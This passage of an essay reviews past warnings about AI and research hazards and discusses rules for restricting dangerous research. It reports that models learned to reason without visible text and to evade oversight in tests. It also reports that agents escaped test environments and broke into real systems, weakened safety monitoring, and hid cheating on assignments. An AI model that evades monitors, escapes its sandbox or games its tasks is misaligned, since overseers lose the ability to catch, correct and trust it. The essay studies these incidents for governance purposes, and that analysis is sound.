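Clear evidence of a decline appeared 17 months later, in December 2026, when AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. For example, models could work out more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without showing its work, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at evading oversight in its tests.

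The speed of this change surprised even people who were watching for it. In May 2026, AISI had interviewed 25 experts for a report on how oversight might get worse (summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

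So the warning was right that monitorability was fragile. OpenAI has studied whether Korbak and colleagues also named the right causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined what makes models better at reasoning without writing and at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect signs that a model will be hard to monitor. Korbak, who was lead author of the 2025 warning, helped with the study while he was at OpenAI.

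The study found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training reason better without writing out their steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity was not one of the four causes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that it is a cause and argues that every leading company should publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in its own models.

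Some changes in architecture had the same effect, as Korbak and colleagues had feared. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing the next word. If so, it is close to what they described, because a model that can repeat its layers has less need to write down intermediate steps.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning and got worse with more training after the initial stage. Wang and colleagues later found almost the opposite, that reinforcement learning can make models better at this, as can training on text that other models wrote. Korbak and colleagues had worried about a different problem, that reinforcement learning would make the reasoning unreadable. Newer models may respond differently from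 older ones, or the result may depend on the kind of training. Either way, by November the March result was no longer enough for reassurance.

The 2025 paper partly anticipated the main cause. Its section on limitations said that fewer tasks would need written reasoning as models learned to do more of it internally. But it listed four things a developer could choose not to do, such as adopting an unusual architecture or interfering with the reasoning during training. A developer can't avoid better text prediction in the same way, because it is the basic aim of a language model's initial training. If that alone makes models harder to monitor, then ordinary progress is the dangerous research direction, and advice to avoid certain methods will only slow the decline in monitorability.

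Two of the four causes can't be scored yet. If companies read the warning and therefore avoided training their models' reasoning, the warning may have prevented some of the harm it described. Whether losing monitorability will lead to serious harm is also unresolved, and depends on whether a model does something terrible that an overseer could have caught by reading its reasoning.

People who signed the same warning also disagree about what it required. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers complained in September that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and others in the argument had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI published tests showing that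 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, and released it anyway. This is compatible with the paper, which set no minimum level of monitorability and allowed developers to weigh it against other things.

### Agents without human control

Some researchers have gone further and named a kind of system that nobody should build. In February 2025, four researchers at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which sorts AI systems into five levels. At the lowest level, a model only produces text and has no influence on what the program does next. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use, and then how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

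Mitchell and colleagues argued that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control to AI agents. An agent's actions might each look safe but cause harm together. An agent might find a way around a safeguard, or leak confidential information even though its user meant well. An agent that can write and run its own code could also cause security breaches its developers had not foreseen. The researchers compared these risks with a nuclear scare in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy, and recommended agents that leave people some control.

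Much of this happened within 18 months. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face itself. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

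OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. That month it also described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. The company said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

Government testers at AISI also had trouble. In August, AISI reported that agents in one hacking test had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It stopped its riskiest hacking tests. It then restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of its work.

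These accounts fit the warning well, especially on security breaches and safeguards. But they don't show that a ban on fully autonomous agents would have prevented the incidents, because that depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Mitchell and colleagues' table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include the ordinary coding agents that programmers use every day. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Anthropic believed its test models were under such constraints, but discovered that they weren't. A company that had promised never to build a fully autonomous agent could have made the same mistake. Better checks that agents stay within their limits, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommended, would have been more useful than a ban.

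The paper's claim about benefits has held up less well, at least under the broad definition. Agents that write and run code now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and people pay a lot for them. A defender of the paper could reply that most of this value comes from agents that people can still interrupt, the kind it recommended. Under the narrow definition, the claim may still be correct.

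The warning that agents would break out of their limits proved correct. The broader judgment that such agents would do more harm than good remains unresolved. The incidents disclosed in 2026 were alarming mainly because of what more capable agents might do in the same situation.

The danger was also fairly easy to foresee. Companies were already selling simple agents in early 2025, it was well known that language models made mistakes, and a system that makes mistakes will do more damage if it can act. Even so, many developers evidently didn't prepare for it well enough.

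### When every author has to name a risk

All of these warnings came from people who chose to give them, so they don't show what ordinary AI researchers foresee. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, required everyone who submitted a paper to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, by Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), closely examines 300 broader impact statements. It looks at the subjects they covered, including privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, as well as how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Later, *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) made all 1,898 statements available for analysis.

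A warning that only names a subject can't be checked. If an author writes that a method could affect privacy, without saying whose privacy, who would violate it, or when, no later event could show that the author was wrong. Many authors also had little interest in writing the statement. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers, respondents tended to be nonchalant about it and to see it as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it. The sample is small, but two hours is not much time to imagine the consequences of a new method, especially for someone trained in mathematics and programming.

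Reviewers could not reject a paper just because its statement was poor. They could flag it for ethical concerns, and if its technical reviews were strong, it went to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl et al., 2021) reports that only 13 papers got that far. That is less than 1% of the number of published statements. The conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. As with the few biology papers that journals flagged, the small number doesn't show whether the rest were harmless.

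A few papers gave much better warnings than the average. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), appeared at that conference and named misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent academic essays as possible misuses. Fraudulent essays written with AI have been familiar to teachers since 2023. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which introduced a method that many image generators later used, warned of fake images and videos of well-known people made for political purposes.

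Both papers described dangers of the research direction they advanced, years before most of the public had heard of it, and both groups published anyway. But these papers are famous because their methods succeeded. Hundreds of other statements probably contain equally sensible warnings about methods that nobody used.

### What people failed to warn about

Some important harms were missing from these warnings or got little attention. Brundage and colleagues mentioned that people had begun putting other people's faces into pornographic videos, but treated this mainly as a sign that the public would soon stop trusting video. A year later the company Deeptrace counted the deepfake videos it could find online and reported that 96% were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. Most of the victims were women, and few were politicians. Brundage and colleagues had noticed the early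 cases but drew the wrong lesson from them, perhaps because they were thinking about national security.

The 2018 report also deliberately left out accidents and races between companies that might neglect safety, calling these threats real and important but beyond its scope. A reader who took the report as a complete list of dangers would not have expected the agent incidents of 2026, which were accidents, or emergent misalignment.

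Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it is known, can easily make people too generous to those who warned. It affects which warnings people remember as well as how they judge them. Few people would now reread the 2025 paper on agents if agents had behaved perfectly. The six warnings from 2018 are also not a random sample of the 19, because a warning is easier to score when something related to it has been in the news.

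The NeurIPS statements offer a way around this, because every author had to write one and publication fixed the wording before anyone knew the outcome. Someone could draw 200 at random, hide the titles, and ask judges which of the harms they describe have occurred and whether the paper contributed to them. Nobody seems to have done it. The main difficulty would be that many of the statements are too vague to score, though the share that can't be scored would also be worth knowing.

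## What rules for choosing and publishing research does this record support?

Funders and companies need rules they can use now, while reviewers still miss some dangerous projects and flag many harmless ones. How strict those rules should be depends on how often reviewers are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Why most flagged projects would be harmless

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are dangerous. Its reviewers catch 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the rest:

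| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 7 | 99 | 106 |
| **Cleared** | 3 | 891 | 894 |

Only about 6.6% of the flagged projects (7 out of 106) are dangerous. The reviewers are reasonably accurate, but there are 99 times as many harmless projects as dangerous ones, so even a modest error rate on the harmless ones produces many false alarms. A flag is still useful to the funder, because a flagged project is about 20 times as likely to be dangerous as a cleared one.

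If the reviewers caught all ten dangerous projects, the share of flagged projects that are dangerous would rise only from 6.6% to about 9%. If they still caught seven but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless projects instead of 10%, it would rise to about 41%.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The base rate matters most. If only one project in 10,000 is dangerous, the same reviewers will be right about fewer than one in 1,000 of the projects they flag.

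### When does restriction still pay?

A 6.6% chance of danger can be enough to justify stopping a project. Restriction pays when:

chance of danger × loss × share of the loss that restriction averts > benefit forgone

The loss is the harm a dangerous project would cause if it went ahead. Restriction usually averts only part of it, because another group may do the same work a year later. If restriction averts 20%, the loss must be about 76 times the benefit, or 1 / (0.066 × 0.2), for restriction to be worthwhile. The funder gives up 106 projects to avert a fifth of the harm from the seven dangerous ones, equal to all the harm from 1.4 dangerous projects.

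Reviewers could justify stopping an experiment that might start a pandemic, because a pandemic can kill millions of people and very few experiments do that much good. Equally accurate reviewers could not justify stopping work on a program that might help people write spam, because spam does far less harm.

The answer depends heavily on how much of the loss restriction would avert. If a rival will release the same thing within weeks, restriction might avert only 1% of the loss, and the loss would have to be about 1,500 times the benefit to justify it. An AI company that holds back alone usually faces this problem.

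People can abuse the formula by naming an enormous loss. If a project might end civilisation, even a one-in-a-billion chance could seem to outweigh any benefit. But stopping research can also carry a tiny chance of disaster, for example if the project would have led to a vaccine that people later need. Someone who relies on a tiny probability should therefore have to explain how the harm would happen and why stopping is less risky.

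Cheaper measures need much less justification. These figures are also invented, and all of them assume a 6.6% chance of danger:

| Measure | Share of loss averted | Share of benefit forgone | Loss must exceed the project's benefit by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the project | 20% | 100% | 76 |
| Publish without the most sensitive details | 10% | 10% | 15 |
| Delay publication while others prepare | 10% | 2% | 3 |

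If the funder can delay a project, it should compare stopping the project with delaying it, not with doing nothing. Stopping prevents another 10% of the loss but gives up another 98% of the benefit, so it is better than delaying only if the loss is more than about 148 times the benefit. If the loss is between 3 and 148 times the benefit, the funder should delay.

The funder could even impose the delay on all 1,000 projects and do without reviewers. The chance that a delayed project is dangerous would then be 1%, and the loss would have to be 20 times the benefit to justify the delay. Nobody would have to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, and the delay would cover the three dangerous projects that the reviewers missed.

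A reversible measure has the further advantage that people can drop it when they learn more. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months and the NIH later relaxed its rules, which limited the harm from that false alarm. But reversibility helps little if nobody has the job of reconsidering. The researchers whose work the NIH paused in 2025 were still waiting for the guidance they needed in December 2026.

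### The unilateralist's curse

A careful funder controls only its own grants. If several groups can each produce or publish the same dangerous result, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose ten groups are considering a dangerous project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. With N groups that each have a chance p of making this mistake, the formula is:

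Chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

All the groups in this model are careful and want what is best for everyone, and they underestimate the value of a project as often as they overestimate it. But a group that holds back because it is too pessimistic has no effect if another goes ahead. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

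Bostrom and colleagues give a real case of one person acting on a mistaken judgment. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many others could have done so before him. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The replication of GPT-2 also roughly fits the model, because most groups held back while two students published their version. GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless, so the optimists were right in this case.

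Real groups read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors aren't independent. This makes it less likely that one group will go ahead alone, but more likely that all of them will be wrong together.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy:

- **Share information.** The groups exchange data and arguments before anyone acts. This takes time, they may not know who the other groups are, and sharing the information may be the very thing they are worried about. They may also still disagree afterwards.
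- **Allow for the curse.** Each group asks how good the project would look if every other group had decided against it. In one version of the model, a group on its own should go ahead if its estimate of the project's value is above zero. With two groups the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error. This requires no communication, but few people can do the calculation, and they have to guess how many other groups there are.
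- **Defer to the group.** Each group follows an existing law, or they all vote and accept the result. In the example with ten groups, a majority would wrongly approve the project only about once in 7,000 times. But this works only if everyone complies and the errors are independent. National laws also just move the problem up a level, because the most permissive country then decides.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a LessWrong post, stresses that the unilateralist's curse is not an inevitable flaw of collective action, because people who know about it and correct for it suffer less from it.

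Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the group has a serious drawback, because many people who made important progress did so against the wishes of almost everyone around them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as a reason to reject the principle.

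Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the times when acting alone went well and forget the rest. They also say scholars used to be far too deferential, so the curse may have helped by counteracting that deference. Scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first, so they may need less encouragement to act independently.

The principle seems most useful for a release that nobody can undo, such as publishing a virus's genome or a model's parameters. It is less suitable for warnings. Robert Pollack acted alone when he telephoned Paul Berg about the SV40 experiment, and Szilard spent years warning colleagues who thought he was wrong. If either had waited for a majority to agree, the discussion would have started later. A warning can do harm if it spreads a dangerous idea, but Pollack's call and Szilard's early letters were private.

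The curse also works in reverse, when any one reviewer can block a project. If five separate bodies must approve a harmless project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the UN Security Council. Adding more reviewers with a veto to make up for inaccurate ones therefore means blocking more harmless projects.

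### When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Supporters of open research say that publication helps people find errors, lets outsiders check what companies claim, and gives defenders the same knowledge as attackers. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, also made a democratic argument in the late 1970s, when they worked out the mechanism of a hydrogen bomb and published it. They argued that nuclear secrecy let a small security elite decide policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think that only four governments knew the mechanism until then, and that it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

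In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to protect against misuse. Publication helps attackers little if they would have discovered the result anyway or lack the skill to use it. The same applies to defenders, who also need a defence that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

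Publishing a software flaw often favours the defenders, because the developer can write one fix and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their attitude to publication from computer security, and that it may not suit AI. No software update can stop people believing a fake voice on the telephone. Their argument is stronger now that people have used faked voices to commit large frauds.

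Publication can favour attackers even in computer security. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, developers had fixed hardly any of the flaws the model had found, so publishing all the details that day would have mainly helped attackers. Publishing them after the fixes would mainly help defenders. The better choice changed within a few months, which suggests that delaying publication will often be better than publishing immediately or never publishing.

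For biology the delay may have to be much longer, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than updating a browser. The researchers who withheld the sequence of a new botulinum toxin sensibly tied its release to the availability of an antitoxin rather than to a date.

Researchers can also publish only part of their work, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but they have to withhold the dangerous part. If the research direction itself is dangerous, that part may be the paper rather than the model's parameters.

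### How much foresight does each rule require?

Any rule for dangerous research requires somebody to predict something, but some rules require much more prediction than others:

| Rule | What people must foresee | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of banned work | Every dangerous kind of work, when they write the list | New dangers are missing, and harmless work fits the wording |
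| Case-by-case review | What a particular project will lead to | Results surprise everyone, or reviewers disagree |
| Staged release | Which signs of harm to look for | Harm goes unnoticed, or comes after the last step |
| Review at several points | What to test for at the next stage | Pressure to continue grows with the money spent |
| Protective work first | Which defences people will need | The defence doesn't work, or arrives too late |

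Fixed lists demand the most foresight, but they let researchers know in advance which work is restricted, and the answer doesn't depend on who is on the committee. They work well for dangers that people understand, such as recreating smallpox, but badly for dangers that are changing quickly. OpenAI wrote most of the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, in December 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026 the company considered that version obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Anthropic's policy had also left hacking out of the dangers that called for special measures.

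The government's July 2026 pathogen policy combines a list with a judgment about how serious the consequences could be, so it relies partly on case-by-case review.

Case-by-case review can consider details that no list would mention. But reviewers must predict the results of work that nobody has done yet, and they often disagree. Review is most useful when reviewers have a known mechanism to check and specialists from neighbouring fields can take part.

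Staged release lets the people in charge observe some of what they would otherwise have to predict. They don't need to know in advance what will go wrong, but they must notice when it does and be able to stop. OpenAI could do this with GPT-2, though it compared each version mainly with the previous one. A better rule would also compare each new version with the last one somebody judged safe as a whole. Staged release can't help once a model's parameters are public.

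### The proposed ban on "precursor" traits

The best current test of a fixed list for AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

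Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before anyone could deploy them (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

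The bill also covers systems that are not superintelligent. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six.

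Supporters argue that companies are building something they can't control. Sanders mentioned the July break-in at Hugging Face when he announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Sanders also told Common Dreams that the companies' leaders publicly admit they don't fully understand the technology. Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill.

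Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish people for what a system might do, even if it had done no harm. It also argues that the ban would cover models already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which is one of the banned traits. Reason adds that the bill doesn't define "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

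The objection about current models is correct, but it may not matter to the sponsors, who want to pause advanced AI development anyway. The phrase "could lead to" is a more serious problem because it sets no minimum probability, and almost any improvement in AI could lead to superintelligence. Reviewers applying this standard would miss very little dangerous research, but nearly everything they flagged could be a false alarm.

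Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the loss. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone can accept thousands of false alarms. But the formula also includes the share of the loss averted, and an American ban wouldn't stop a Chinese company such as Moonshot. To address this, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. If other countries refused to join, the ban would avert much less of the loss.

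A rule that lists traits of systems can cover systems that a rule listing research topics would miss. Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, so a ban on hacking research would not have stopped it, but a ban on systems that can hack would have covered it. Testing a finished model for a trait is also much easier than predicting which research will produce that trait.

The disadvantage is that a developer may discover the trait only after building the model, and would then already possess a banned system. The bill's new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but removing an ability that comes from general skill may not be possible, as Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests.

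Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. This narrower ban would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it needs a measurable definition of recursive self-improvement. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A law could limit such speedups, but METR's estimate is uncertain, and a company could dispute it in court.

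### Reviewing a model at every stage

OpenAI proposes to look at each model repeatedly instead of deciding everything in advance. On 18 November 2026 it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage:

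1. **Research.** OpenAI trains the model without live internet access and has teams of its models try to escape. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work.
2. **Use by employees.** Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.
3. **Public release.** OpenAI runs further tests and examines alerts from internal use. Outside testers also check its most capable models.

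In principle, repeated review greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the funder with 1,000 projects reviews the 106 flagged ones again, just as accurately and with independent errors. About 15 would still be flagged, 5 of them dangerous. The share of flagged projects that are dangerous would rise from 6.6% to 33%, and the loss would have to be only about 15 times the benefit to justify stopping them. However, the funder would miss five dangerous projects instead of three, so it should keep cheap safeguards on all 106.

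Later reviews can also draw on evidence that didn't exist earlier. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for long tasks. After the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests, which a single review before release could not have used.

The early start of these reviews also matters, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and a review held only before public release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and recommends structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this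 an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI's complexity makes it hard to argue such a case rigorously.

Supporters can point to two times OpenAI delayed its own work. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it paused work on its most capable models for eleven days after one of them gained limited internet access. Both decisions suggest that the reviews can stop a model, at least for a while.

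Critics have good reason for doubt, because OpenAI is judging its own products. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, but only if this doesn't raise the overall level of risk. That clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, much as in the unilateralist's curse. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, and wants a court to order safeguards.

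The reviews also cover individual models, not research directions. Reviewers can find that a particular model is unsafe to release, but they don't consider whether OpenAI should be developing a kind of model that is harder to monitor. By the time of a review, the company has often spent a lot of money on training, which makes a permanent stop unlikely.

Companies would find it easier to stop if their rivals had to stop too. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Since lower perplexity seems to make models harder to monitor, perplexity may still be a useful trigger for closer testing. Such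 an agreement would be a form of the third remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and would have the same weakness if one capable company stayed out.

### Paying for protection first

Stopping dangerous work is only one way to reduce the danger. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, 2022) recommends that governments and funders change the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include ways to make another technology safer, defences against its misuse, and less risky substitutes, such as solar power, which provides electricity without the emissions from coal.

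Funding protection requires less precise foresight than banning research. A funder can pay for better protective equipment, vaccines or software security without knowing which of 1,000 projects is dangerous. Suppose a defence reduces the harm from every dangerous project by 10%, including the three that reviewers missed. It would avert as much harm as stopping one dangerous project completely. Restricting the 106 flagged projects averts as much harm as stopping 1.4 dangerous ones, but gives up the benefits of all 106. The defence is therefore better value if it costs less than the benefits of about 76 projects.

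Mistakenly funding a defence also usually does less harm than mistakenly banning research, because an unneeded defence wastes some of the funder's money, while a ban may prevent useful research for years.

Project Glasswing tried to put this into practice by letting defenders use Mythos Preview before criminals had anything similar. OpenAI makes the same argument in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can help defenders more than attackers, and asks governments to spend more on security and fix long-standing weaknesses such as poorly maintained software. OpenAI has an interest in this advice because it sells the models that defenders would use, but the advice is still sensible.

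The approach has limits. Knowledge that protects people can also help an attacker or make AI more capable, as RLHF did. Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule is meant to reduce that problem but can't catch every side effect. Some defences also don't work. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, for example, wasn't accurate enough to use alone. For some dangers, such as mirror life, there may be no good defence. The scientists who warned about mirror life proposed making useful mirror molecules without a living cell, which Sandbrink and colleagues would call a substitute.

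Sandbrink and colleagues also want to delay dangerous technologies, which is as hard as any other restriction because someone has to identify them and get competitors to cooperate. The case for funding protective technologies is therefore stronger than the case for the whole principle, especially where reviewers are inaccurate.

### Keeping score

Any of these rules would be easier to evaluate if people recorded their hazard judgments in a form others could check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company already estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. If OpenAI stored those estimates with a date and an exact description of the harm, someone could score them later.

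A useful record would state:

- what harm the reviewer expects, by what mechanism and by what date;
- how likely the harm is if the project goes ahead, and how likely if it doesn't;
- what the reviewer recommended and what people actually did;
- what evidence would count as a hit or a false alarm.

Each reviewer should write this description before seeing anyone else's opinion. If the description would help an attacker, a trusted body could keep it sealed until it is safe to open.

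Scoring reviewers' predictions only against the final harm would take too long. If 1% of projects were dangerous, a funder with 1,000 projects would have only ten dangerous ones to learn from. If reviewers caught seven of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If they caught 70 of 100 dangerous projects, out of 10,000 in total, the range would narrow to about 60% to 79%. Funders would therefore need to pool their records.

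Reviewers can get quicker feedback by scoring each claim in a judgment separately. Within a year or two, it is often clear whether a project succeeded, whether the result could do what the reviewer feared, and whether another group produced the same thing. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic could have recorded a probability that a rival would match Mythos Preview within six months. GPT-5.5 matched it on some hacking tests within weeks but was still worse at developing exploits, so the forecast would have needed to define "match" exactly.

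Records alone won't show what would have happened if reviewers had let the projects they stopped go ahead. Where the dangers are minor, a funder could choose half of the flagged projects at random, let them proceed with extra safeguards, and compare the results with what the reviewers predicted. It could also have specialists re-examine a random sample of cleared projects. Nobody should run such an experiment with a potential pandemic virus, but testing whether reviewers can recognise smaller dangers would give some evidence about whether to trust them on larger ones.
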